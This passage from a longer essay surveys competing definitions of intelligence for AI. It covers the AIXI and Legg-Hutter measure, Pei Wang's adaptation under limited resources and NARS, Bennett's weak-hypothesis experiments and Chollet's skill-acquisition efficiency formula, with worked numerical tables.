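Another objection is that although AIXI solves problems by a suitable method, the solutions are not its own. In *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, a philosophy thesis at the University of York, Kyambadde (2023) sets one outward condition for general intelligence and three inner ones. The outward condition is that a system must solve both familiar and new problems in a way comparable to human intelligence. The inner conditions are that it must take in meaningful information about the problem, turn that information into a solution by a reliable and appropriate process, and start and direct the process itself.

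The thesis illustrates the last condition with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. The machine responded to its opponent's moves, and its method was sound because the chess master did the thinking. It failed only the last condition, because the thinking was someone else's. Kyambadde says the machine would still fail if the operator had predicted every situation and programmed a response to each, which is very close to Block's case.

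According to Kyambadde, AIXI meets every condition except self-direction. He describes it as searching through a set of programs that people have written and installed, and choosing the one with the best balance between reward and the computation required. Hutter defined a different agent. AIXI's programs are hypotheses about its environment, they include everything the reference machine can run, and nobody has to write them. AIXI's choices don't depend on how much computation is required.

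A better version of the objection would start with the reference machine and the source of rewards, which people choose for AIXI. Leike and Hutter showed that a designer can rig the reference machine, and a designer who did so would deserve the credit or blame for what AIXI did. With a more ordinary machine, AIXI could learn things its designer never knew, and it would be odd to credit the designer with those.

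The condition may also exclude people, who do not choose their genes, their first language or what causes them pain. Kyambadde answers that feelings give a person an inner self that connects thoughts to the world and controls actions, and he wants AI systems to have states that play the same role. Even if AIXI lacks such states, it may lack only autonomy and not intelligence, just as a lawyer who argues whatever case her firm gives her can still be brilliant.

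### An agent that loses its legs

A contributor to an online forum raised a different objection to the Legg-Hutter definition. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments, but it has not become less intelligent. The contributor concluded that "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" defines general competence, and that intelligence is only one contributor to competence, along with senses, limbs, memory and processing speed. In the extreme case, an agent that could directly set every part of its world to whatever state it wanted would achieve any goal without thinking or even perceiving anything. The contributor argued that confusing competence with intelligence also leads people to call companies superintelligent, although companies act on the world in very different ways from individuals.

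This is a good objection to the phrase but a weaker one to the formula. In the formula, the agent is a policy, and its legs belong to the environment. Losing them moves the policy from an environment where the command "walk" works to one where the command does nothing. The sum includes both environments whether or not the agent has lost its legs. If the policy scores 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other, and each has a weight of 1/16, together they always contribute about 0.08. The objection still applies to tests of real robots and animals, because the tester sees only what the brain and body achieve together.

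The contributor proposed three levels at which an agent turns observations into actions. The lowest consists of habits and stored responses. The next is understanding, a set of models that the agent can combine to deal with a new situation. The highest is intelligence, the process that creates and revises those models. Intelligence affects competence only indirectly, and an observer can detect it only by putting the agent in an unfamiliar situation. If the agent's models already suit its world, it can succeed without using its intelligence.

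One reader objected that "intelligence" already covers every mental ability, so using the word for only one of them would cause confusion. The reader imagined a hunter-gatherer who cannot climb a thorny tree and works out how to knock down its fruit with a long branch from another tree. People probably use "intelligence" for this kind of problem-solving more often than for anything else. The contributor replied that the hunter-gatherer might only be combining existing models, which would count as understanding rather than intelligence. This reply is consistent, but it excludes one of the most natural examples of intelligence, and the contributor conceded that a different word might be better.

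Another reader suggested distinguishing skill at achieving goals from skill at forming accurate beliefs. A highly intelligent person with little willpower may achieve little, and a system that only watched the world, with no wish or ability to change it, could also be very intelligent. The contributor agreed that forming accurate beliefs was close to the third level. The reader also treated generality as separate, since the Go program AlphaGo is very good at one game, while most animals are less intelligent but can do many more kinds of things.

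AIXI does well on this scheme too. Its weighted programs are models that it can apply to new situations, and it revises them whenever one makes a wrong prediction, so it has both the second and third levels. The contributor also mentioned a fourth level, which improves the learning process itself. AIXI lacks this level because its learning rule never changes.

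## Intelligence as adaptation with limited knowledge and resources

Much of the criticism of AIXI concerns its unlimited computation. Pei Wang included limits in his 1995 definition of intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and resources are insufficient when it has one but lacks the time or memory to run it.

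### Three conditions

An emergency doctor works under such limits. She can think about only a few things at once, and her memory is limited. Patients arrive while she is busy with others, and a correct diagnosis is useless if it comes too late. The next patient may have a disease she has never seen.

In Wang's terms, the doctor is finite, works in real time and is open. A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory, so it has to manage them. For a system working in real time, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. An open system accepts any task or information that it can perceive or read, even if the task is beyond its present skills or the information contradicts its beliefs. These conditions apply to the system's situation as a whole, so the doctor still meets them even though she can bandage a finger without thinking.

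Wang contrasts intelligence with computation in the textbook sense, where a programmer defines a problem exactly, finds an algorithm for it and runs it. The same input always leads to the same output. A payroll program has all the knowledge and time it needs, so by Wang's definition it has no intelligence, however useful it is. He says the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, which in animals is called instinct. Instinct is often better in a stable environment because it is simpler and needs fewer resources. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither instinct nor intelligence works. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to remain useful.

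The idea owes a lot to the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who argued that people make reasonable decisions without considering every possibility. But Wang's requirement is stricter than Simon's "bounded rationality". A system with limited resources may still have enough if it accepts only easy tasks, but an open system can't restrict its tasks this way.

### Adaptation as an effort

Wang uses "adaptation" for the attempt to apply past experience to the future, and he judges an adjustment by the experience the system had when it made it. He sees no alternative, because nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past, or even gives a known probability that it will. Suppose a commuter gets stuck on a bridge ten mornings in a row and switches to the tunnel. The next day the tunnel floods and she is two hours late. By this definition she adapted, although she would have done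 better to stay with the bridge.

Wang also restricts "adaptation" to changes that happen within one system's lifetime and depend on its experience. Natural selection doesn't count, because mutations arise regardless of what an animal has experienced and are kept or lost afterwards.

This makes intelligence independent of luck, which seems right in the commuter's case. It also means a system could always adjust sensibly, fail at everything and still count as adaptive. For this reason, some of Wang's critics think he gives success too small a role.

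### How NARS revises a belief

Wang's own attempt to build such a system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It has no axioms about the world, in the sense that it can revise anything it believes about it. NARS attaches two numbers to each belief, a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Here $w$ is the amount of evidence, $w^+$ is the amount in favour, and $k$ is a constant, usually 1.

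If NARS has observed ten buses and nine were late, its belief that buses are late has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If four of the next ten are late, pooling the evidence lowers the frequency to 13/20, or 0.65, but raises the confidence to 20/21, or about 0.95, because the estimate is now based on more observations. If NARS had observed only one bus and it was late, the frequency would be 1 and the confidence 0.5.

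A statistician could record the same difference with a probability distribution over the share of late buses. Another of Wang's reasons for departing from probability theory is that its rules require a set of beliefs to be consistent. A system that never has time to compare all its beliefs cannot ensure this. NARS tries to reduce the inconsistencies it finds, but must keep working while others remain.

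NARS usually has many tasks in progress, and it divides its time among them according to priorities based on experience. It drops some memories to make room for others. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may draw on different beliefs the second time and give a different answer. Its rules of inference are built in, but nearly all its skills must come from experience. Wang doesn't recommend it for any problem that already has an efficient algorithm.

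### Why AIXI does not qualify

AIXI meets part of Wang's definition, since it starts without knowing which environment it is in and learns from every observation. But it is not finite, because it can weigh every program before each action, and it does not work in real time, because its environment pauses until it has finished. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version, is finite, but it still has all the time it needs to finish its procedure in every round.

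Wang also objects to the assumption that the environment follows a computable probability rule. He says that, under this assumption, the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. This objection is unfair as stated, since an action in Legg and Hutter's scheme can affect everything that follows, just as a chess move changes the board, and only the rule stays fixed. Wang is more convincing when he warns against treating a physicist's description of the world as the world itself. An agent with limited resources needs simplified descriptions, and these may not be equivalent to one another.

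So the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition. He sees NARS and AIXI as answers to different problems that are both called intelligence, and he doesn't conclude that Legg and Hutter are wrong.

### Superfluous or wrong?

Legg and Hutter considered Wang's definition and several others that mention limited resources, and called such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if the limits are unavoidable, every agent has them and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They made a similar objection to Warren Smith's test, which included only problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They wrote that if a breakthrough allowed agents to solve harder problems,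 those agents would surely be more intelligent.

They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Its brain is far smaller, but we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person. They still think engineers should try to get as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computation. Their measure does favor one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns from less data starts earning rewards sooner.

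Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. He answers the charge that limits are superfluous by arguing that psychologists can leave them out because the people they compare all have them. A definition that also covers machines has to include them, he says, because theorists routinely design machines, such as AIXI, without limits.

The rat is not much of a problem for Wang's definition, which doesn't divide ability by brain size. Both the rat and the person face more than they can fully work out, and both adapt. The definition also allows much faster machines to be intelligent. A computer a billion times faster than today's would still have insufficient resources if it accepted any task, because some tasks would be too hard for it. A machine would lose its claim to intelligence only if its resources were truly unlimited. Legg and Hutter's objection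 is a good one in that case, since it is strange for an agent to stop being intelligent because someone gave it more time to think.

### Dividing achievement by resources

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to combine the two approaches. Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, describes a modified version of Legg and Hutter's definition in which intelligence is, roughly, how efficiently a system uses its resources to earn rewards across the environments that are relevant to it. A simple way to write the idea is

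$$\sum_{\mu} \nu(\mu)\, \frac{V_\mu^\pi}{Q_\mu^\pi}$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected reward, as before, $Q_\mu^\pi$ is the amount of computation the agent uses, and $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of each environment.

The table compares two agents that earn the same reward in every environment, although one uses a million times as much computation as the other. It also includes an agent that always presses the red button.

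| Agent | Average reward | Operations per action | Reward per billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal | 0.8 | 1 billion | 0.8 |
| Wasteful | 0.8 | 1 million billion | 0.0000008 |
| Always presses red | 0.1 | 1 | 100 million |

Legg and Hutter would rank the frugal and wasteful agents equally, but under the ratio, the frugal agent is a million times as intelligent.

For Wang, the wasteful agent has no intelligence if it just runs a fixed procedure that checks every possibility. If both agents are adaptive systems of the same kind, the frugal one is more intelligent. Wang (2022) makes the second claim in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, about versions of NARS that differ in how efficiently they use time and memory. But he does not specify how to weigh efficiency against other strengths, and he expects that some versions will not be comparable at all.

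The ratio can give a very high score to an agent that does almost nothing but uses very few resources, which is why the button-presser scores 125 million times as high as the frugal agent. Legg and Hutter's rat is a milder case of the same problem. A ratio is a reasonable way to choose between agents that achieve about the same, but it is a bad measure of intelligence when their achievements differ.

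Goertzel doesn't think his own version is a foundation for understanding intelligence in general. He admits he is speculating, but he suspects that reward may matter mainly to early-stage minds living with scarcity, and that a mind far beyond ours might not experience time as a linear sequence in which to make predictions.

A better way to count resources is to measure how long the agents take to act. On a computer that performs a trillion operations a second, the frugal agent acts within a millisecond, while the wasteful one takes almost 17 minutes. They would still do equally well at correspondence chess, but only the frugal one could drive a car. They tie on Legg and Hutter's measure because its environment always waits for the agent's next move.

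Stuart Russell's similar idea of "bounded optimality" requires the most successful behaviour possible with the available information and computing power. An examiner can therefore hold the machine fixed and compare how much different programs achieve on it, which penalises wasted resources without rewarding programs that do little. Legg and Hutter are then right that a definition needs no separate term for efficiency, as long as the environments have deadlines, but theirs have none. Wang thinks Russell came closer than Simon but still fell short, because choosing the best program from a given set is not enough. NARS has to put together a new way of dealing with each problem, under time pressure that it can't predict.

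### The exchange of 2020

Wang's paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2019, and the journal published a set of commentaries on it in 2020. The commentators included Legg and François Chollet, who already had their own definitions. Legg's has no limit on resources, and Chollet's counts the experience a system needs but not the computation. Two other commentaries argue that results should have a larger role than Wang gives them.

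In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge and too few resources is a key sign of intelligence. They also agree that success alone is little evidence of intelligence, since a nematode worm thrives with very simple behaviour. But they think Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system.

One is the "Resilient Expert", which knows so much and has so many backup methods that it never lacks what it needs. Bees come close to this when they navigate, using landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and a running record of their own speed and direction. Crosby and Shevlin accept that navigation is only one task, and that Wang allows for single tasks in which a system has all it needs. But they argue that an expert could be equally well prepared in every area and still be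 intelligent.

The other is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer of magnificent symphonies who cannot reliably feed or dress himself. Crosby and Shevlin say that most of us are fragile geniuses. Without our culture's knowledge and technology, we would struggle to find food or treat an injury, yet modern life hardly requires less intelligence than life in the Stone Age. They conclude that the definition should take some account of how difficult a system's tasks are and how well it performs them.

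The composer is the weaker of these examples. Because no known procedure is certain to produce a great symphony, he always composes with insufficient knowledge, so Wang can call him intelligent. The expert is harder for Wang to explain. He could say that it was intelligent while it was acquiring its knowledge and now relies on what it learned. That would fit a retired surgeon, but much of a bee's navigation is inherited, and Wang would have to call that part instinct. Anyone who thinks the inherited part is also intelligent is using a different concept, closer to Legg and Hutter's.

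Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, defended John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) focuses on what it means to have a goal. Sutton proposes that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. For example, a thermostat seems to be trying to keep the room warm to the person who sets it, but is a mechanism with a faulty part to the person who repairs it.

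On Sutton's view, whether a system has goals depends partly on who is observing it and what they want to know. AIXI easily counts as having goals, because its definition specifies which action it chooses but gives no mechanism for finding that action. NARS counts only when observers find its goals a better guide to its behaviour than its rules of inference. In assessing intelligence, Sutton therefore asks whether a system's results are the most useful thing to know about it, while Wang asks how experience changes what the system does.

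### Measuring the rate of improvement

In his 2022 paper, Wang distinguishes skill from intelligence, and the distinction also bears on Crosby and Shevlin's complaint. Skill is a system's problem-solving ability at time $t$, written $S(t)$. The rate at which that ability is changing, $S'(t)$, is closer to what he means by intelligence.

An ordinary program's skill $S(t)$ is constant, so $S'(t)$ is zero. In conventional machine learning, skill rises during training and then levels off, so $S'(t)$ falls back to zero. For an adaptive system such as NARS, Wang expects $S'(t)$ to stay roughly constant, because the built-in learning mechanism does not change. He doubts that a system's skill could realistically improve at an ever faster rate.

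This resembles the distinction between current skill and learning speed. Like Chollet, Wang concludes from it that a skill test can show roughly how fast people learn, because they start life with similar abilities, but can't do this for programs.

Wang's claim that IQ already measures $S'(t)$ is less secure. It relies on the original IQ formula, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age. Legg and Hutter point out that psychologists have abandoned mental age and that modern scores are relative to other people's. Skill also cannot rise at a constant rate forever if the score has a maximum. An examiner would have to keep adding new or harder tasks, and the measured rate would then depend on which tasks the examiner chose.

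This measure is also in some tension with Wang's definition. He defines adaptation as an attempt, but $S(t)$ counts successes. The commuter who drove into the flooded tunnel would have a negative $S'(t)$ that morning. Wang could reply that a test only provides evidence about a system's capacity to adapt, and he does say that no single test can settle the matter. Even so, the measure reintroduces success as a criterion, which is much of what Crosby and Shevlin wanted.

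The same paper finds some overlap between Wang's definition and Chollet's, which also concerns how a system acquires skill. But Wang considers Chollet's test, a set of visual puzzles, too specialised for NARS. He also sees no point in giving human problems to a robot with completely different senses.

### Program, body and environment

Michael Timothy Bennett starts from Wang's definition and objects to treating intelligence as a property of software. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writes the success of an AI system as

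$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

where $f_1$ is the program, $f_2$ is the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. If someone crosses two wires in a robot so that "left" turns it right, a program that never missed the door may now never find it. The program itself is unchanged. Bennett concludes that claims about success based on $f_1$ alone are pointless.

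Bennett calls the opposite view "computational dualism", after Descartes, who believed that mind and body interact through the pineal gland. In AI, he argues, a Turing machine plays the same role. He cites Leike and Hutter's result that the choice of reference machine can make almost any agent look optimal, and treats it as a symptom of this mistake.

Bennett instead judges program, body and environment as one system. System A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task B can and some others. Learning speed and energy use count because they affect which tasks a system can complete. The wasteful agent would be less adaptable than the frugal one where fuel or time ran out, and equally adaptable where neither did. This approach is more sensible than dividing by resources, and it gives the button-presser no advantage for using few resources.

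But many systems cannot be ranked this way. If A can play chess and nurse the sick, while B can play chess and navigate, neither is more adaptable than the other. Bennett's argument rules out a ranking of software that holds for every body and environment, but it allows narrower comparisons. For example, an engineer can run two chess programs on the same laptop against the same opponents and find out which is better under those conditions.

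### Weak hypotheses and short ones

Bennett also proposes a replacement for simplicity as a guide to choosing between hypotheses. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a finite vocabulary of basic conditions, each either true or false in any state of the world. The vocabulary represents the machinery a system has for sensing, remembering and acting. A statement is any set of these conditions that can all be true together, and a hypothesis $m$ is a statement used as a rule. Its extension, $Z_m$, contains every statement that includes all the conditions in $m$. The weakness of the hypothesis is the size of this set:

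$$w(m) = |Z_m|$$

A weak hypothesis rules out little. Bennett advises choosing the weakest hypothesis that still gives exactly the right answers in the known cases.

One of his examples can be restated with four-bit strings. The learner sees the first two bits and has to supply the last two. It knows that 01 becomes 0101 and that 11 becomes 1111. One hypothesis consists of two conditions, that the third bit equals the first and that the fourth equals the second. The other is a single condition, *z*, which is true only of 0101 and 1111.

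| Hypothesis | Conditions | Complete strings that satisfy it | Answer for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first two bits | 2 | 0000, 0101, 1010, 1111 | 1010 |
| *z* | 1 | 0101, 1111 | None |

Both fit the known cases. A learner that prefers the shortest hypothesis picks *z* and has no answer when it sees 10, while one that prefers the weakest copies the bits and gets 1010. A rule's weakness depends on how many cases it covers, but its length depends on how it is expressed, and *z* is short only because the vocabulary has a single term for it.

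Bennett proves that weaker hypotheses are more likely to carry over to a larger task that contains the known one. The proof assumes that all tasks the vocabulary can express are equally likely. This is a strong assumption because real tasks tend to have patterns in common.

Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had a term for "copy the first two bits, unless the second bit is 0, in which case any output is allowed". That rule fits both known cases and is true of ten complete strings, so it is weaker than plain copying, but it is useless for the input 10. Bennett replies that a system's body determines its vocabulary, so nobody has to choose one. That may be true of an animal, but in a computer experiment the researcher still chooses the vocabulary.

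### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett tested the two preferences on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, so each operation had 16 correct strings, one for each possible input. In each trial, Bennett's program removed the bit at one position from every string, and the learner had to restore it. The program found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted a sample of complete strings, then checked whether each one reproduced exactly the 16 correct strings. Each sample size had between 75 and 256 trials, and the table gives the share in which each hypothesis succeeded.

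| Strings in the sample | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did better in every row. In his 2025 survey, Bennett describes this as an improvement of 110 to 500%, but those figures are the weakest hypothesis's success rate as a percentage of the shortest one's, so the improvement was 10 to 400%. Both extremes come from the smallest samples. The 400% improvement is a success rate of 5% against 1%, and the 10% improvement is 11% against 10%, which is well within the margin of error. The results from larger samples are more reliable, and there the weakest hypothesis succeeded two to three times as often as the shortest.

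Bennett also reports the average share of the 16 correct strings that each hypothesis recovered. For addition with six examples, the weakest hypothesis recovered 75% and the shortest 48%. This measure inherently favours weakness, because it doesn't penalise accepting wrong strings and a weaker hypothesis accepts more strings of every kind. The success rates in the table don't have this bias.

The experiments covered two operations on very small numbers, in a vocabulary of logical expressions that Bennett chose. "Shortest" meant the fewest conditions in that vocabulary, which is not the same as Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett says a direct comparison between the two is impossible in his framework, because it would bring back the separate interpreter he wants to avoid. The results are therefore evidence against one simple way of preferring short rules, and only indirect evidence against AIXI's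 preference. In his later survey, he says the preferences for simple rules and for weak rules can work together, and that simple rules tend to be weak when a system has a good vocabulary.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because each extra condition can double the number of statements to search. A vocabulary of 50 conditions allows up to $2^{50}$ statements, or about a million billion. Bennett acknowledges that the vocabulary has to be small for the search to be practical. He defines an artificial general intelligence as an agent that always selects the weakest hypothesis. If the vocabulary were large, an agent that did this by searching every statement would be using the method that Wang does not call intelligent.

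## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Wang's definition concerns systems that are short of knowledge, time and memory. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet focuses on one resource, information. He asks how much prior knowledge and how much experience a system needs to become good at something new.

One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and in 2019 it beat the world champions. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. The program was extremely skilled, but it played badly against strategies that were not in its training.

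### How developers buy skill

Step by step, Chollet's argument is this:

1. A system's skill at a task depends on what its developers built in, what it has experienced and how well it generalises, which means coping with situations that neither it nor its developers prepared for.
2. More built-in knowledge or more training data can make up for poor generalisation. With an unlimited supply of either, developers can "buy" any level of skill.
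3. A system's skill therefore does not show how well it generalises, unless we also know what it started with and what it has seen.
4. Intelligence is the ability to generalise to new tasks, and skill is only what that ability produces.
5. A measure of intelligence must therefore compare the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience it needed.

Step 2 is true of chess and any other task whose situations developers can list or sample in advance, but less true of looking after a toddler. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) points out that skill can replace intelligence only where all the conditions are known, because a skill includes no instructions for conditions that nobody foresaw. Developers can't give a system complete skill in advance at a task that keeps changing, so lasting success at such a task is some evidence of generalisation,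 even without a record of the training data.

Step 4 is a proposal about what "intelligence" should mean, and people can reject it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) imagines a language model with frozen weights and deterministic output that answers every question on some subject correctly. The paper argues that this model is still intelligent within that subject, even though it can no longer learn. It treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension, so a system can be highly intelligent and a poor learner, or the reverse.

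Pfister and Jud agree with Chollet and point to the history of AI. Researchers once expected chess, Go, image recognition and translation to require intelligence. Whenever a program succeeded, people decided it was not intelligent, often because it had tried a huge number of possibilities or because the intelligence seemed to be its programmers'. Chollet argues that this happened because people were looking for the ability that produces skills but kept testing for the skills themselves.

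Whether current AI counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that AI already has general intelligence because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performance, and not under Chollet's.

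### Tasks, curricula and skill programs

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account the system's priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. To make this definition precise, he separates the learner from the skills it produces. A task presents situations and scores the responses. During training, the learner responds to some of these situations and gets feedback. This whole sequence is its curriculum. The learner then produces a skill program, which is tested without further help from the learner.

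For example, an engineer might study a factory for a month and then write the software to run it. The engineer is the learner, and the software is the skill program. The software is skilled if the factory runs well, but the intelligence belongs to the engineer.

Chollet measures everything else in program lengths. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the required level in the test, and $K(S)$ its Kolmogorov complexity. He also uses $K(S \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ given $x$ as input. This length is small if $x$ is close to $S$.

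Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the training nor the learner's built-in knowledge supplies:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid B, L_0)}{K(S)}$$

Here $B$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and $L_0$ is the learner before training starts. If a robot learns to walk on dry floors and the test also uses dry floors, $B$ will pass the test and the difficulty is close to 0. If the test is on ice and nothing the robot learned on dry floors helps, the difficulty is close to 1. The formula includes $L_0$ because otherwise developers who expected ice could program the robot for it and still get credit for a difficult generalisation.

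Priors are the share of the solution that the learner has from the start:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid L_0)}{K(S)}$$

Experience is the useful information that the learner receives during training, again as a share of the solution:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \big[ K(S \mid L_t) - K(S \mid L_t, d_t) \big]$$

where $L_t$ is the learner at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives then. Irrelevant data adds nothing to the total, and neither does repeating something the learner knows. But if the learner fails to take in a useful fact, the fact counts again the next time it comes up, which is how a slow learner accumulates a large total.

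### The formula and an example

The formula averages over all the tasks $T$ in the chosen scope, and for each task it adds up the possible curricula $C$:

$$I = \operatorname*{avg}_{T} \Big[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \,\Big]$$

The weight $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on the task, $\theta_T$ is the required skill level, and $p_C$ is the probability of the curriculum. Only curricula that bring the learner to the required level count, so a learner that never reaches it scores nothing for the task.

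The table compares four learners on one task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. All the weights are 1.

| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Primed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Preprogrammed | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Quick and Slow both start with 100 useful bits. Quick reaches the required level after another 400 and Slow after another 900, so Quick scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1.0 and Slow scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

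Primed's developers gave it 300 more useful bits than Quick, and it needs 300 fewer from experience, so its priors and experience still add up to 0.5. But its extra knowledge covers part of what the training leaves out, so it has less generalising to do and scores lower. Preprogrammed has the entire solution built in, performs perfectly from the first step and scores 0.

The probabilities matter when a learner depends on good teaching. If Quick could reach the required level only with a carefully planned curriculum that came up one time in ten, its score would fall to 0.1.

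### Comparison with the Legg-Hutter measure

Both measures combine results from many tasks, and both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, but they use it for different purposes.

| | Legg-Hutter measure | Chollet's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every computable environment with limited total reward | A scope that someone chooses |
| Weight of each task | Higher for simpler environments | Higher for tasks that someone values more |
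| Use of program length | To measure how simple an environment is | To measure difficulty, priors and experience |
| Success | Expected total reward | Reaching a required level of skill |
| Prior knowledge | No deduction | Part of the divisor |
| Experience | Counts only through reward missed while learning | Part of the divisor |
| Computation | Free | Free |

The largest difference between the two measures comes from the divisor in Chollet's formula. If a designer gave an agent a list of the right actions for the simplest environments, the list would raise its Legg-Hutter score but not its score under Chollet's formula.

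AIXI should do well on both measures. With an ordinary reference machine, its equation contains almost no information about any particular task, so its priors are close to zero, and it makes very good use of what it observes. Chollet's formula doesn't support critics who reject AIXI as brute force, because it ignores how long a learner spends computing on each example.

Chollet recognises that efficiency could also cover time, energy and computation, but his formula includes only information. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a broader measure, which weighs a system's gain in competence against the data, energy, development and time it uses, and also accounts for how well the system keeps itself alive or in working order meanwhile. This suits animals, which can starve while they are learning. But anyone using the measure has to decide how much energy to treat as equivalent to one more example.

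### Can anyone calculate the score?

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because every quantity in the fraction depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true values.

He also objects, more damagingly, that generalisation difficulty depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching machines changes a complexity by at most a fixed amount, and Chollet treats his quantities as independent of the machine apart from this constant. But Chollet divides one complexity by another, so the constant can greatly change the result. If the two lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.01, which means the task requires hardly any generalisation. On a machine that needs an extra million bits for everything, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100,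 or almost 1, which means it requires little except generalisation.

No one would choose a machine that wastes a million bits, but even an extra 100 bits would raise the difficulty in this example to about 0.5. The effect is smaller for tasks with long solutions. Gurevich accepts that a tester could choose one machine with as little built-in information as possible, but someone would again have to judge which machines are reasonable.

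Gurevich points out that Chollet proves no theorems with his formula, and doubts that the approach needs a formula. Chollet says that many definitions may be valid, and that he wants his to be useful by changing how researchers think about the problem and giving them a basis for new tests. This is a fair defence, but it makes the formula mainly a precise list of what a tester should control for.

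*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses a measure of difficulty that anyone can compute. Its tasks are small worlds, each governed by a combination of rules, and the difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the researchers hold back. This approach limits the tasks to a narrow range of generalisation. According to the paper, three of its four levels test only what Chollet calls local generalisation, handling new cases of a familiar kind. The top level is a small step towards broad generalisation.

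### Which tasks, and how much skill?

Suppose one person learns puzzles efficiently and another learns nursing efficiently, and each is poor at the other's subject. Which of them is more intelligent depends on how much the examiner values each subject. Aguilera Briones warns that measures of learning efficiency may end up testing aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Chollet answers that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, so it is better to state that scope openly. The "no free lunch" theorems support this view. As Pfister and Jud explain, a learner can beat others on some problems only by assuming that its world has certain regularities. The more it assumes, the more efficiently it learns where the assumptions are true, and the more likely it is that some of them will be false. Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine also favours some worlds over others, but this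 preference is harder to see.

A system could also learn very efficiently, but only up to a low ceiling. For example, Quick might never get above 65% skill, while Slow eventually reaches 100%. Quick could still score twice as much as Slow if the required level is 60%, but it would score nothing if the required level is 90%.

Chen describes a milder case, in which one student learns faster until both know 90% of a subject, and the other learns faster after that. He concludes that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't assume this, because it counts the total experience needed to reach a level, even if the rate changes along the way. But Chen is right that the ranking can depend on which level the examiner chooses. Chollet also gives a version of the formula that uses the highest skill each learner can reach. In that version,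 a low maximum lowers the score, though high enough efficiency could make up for it.

### Should innate knowledge lower the score?

Primed needs less training than Quick and ends up just as skilled, yet it gets a lower score. This seems right in some cases. A foal can stand within an hour or two of birth and a baby takes most of a year, but few people would conclude that the foal is more intelligent.

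Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans*, adopt Chollet's framework. If two agents reach the same proficiency, they consider the one with less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage more intelligent. They note that chimpanzees can learn sign language, but much more slowly than people, which suggests that chimpanzees are less intelligent in this respect. But if people are born with a readiness for language that chimpanzees lack, that is a built-in advantage, and their speed counts for less as evidence of intelligence. A formula that deducts this readiness would narrow the gap between the two species. People who think a gift for language is a large part of human intelligence would find that result perverse.

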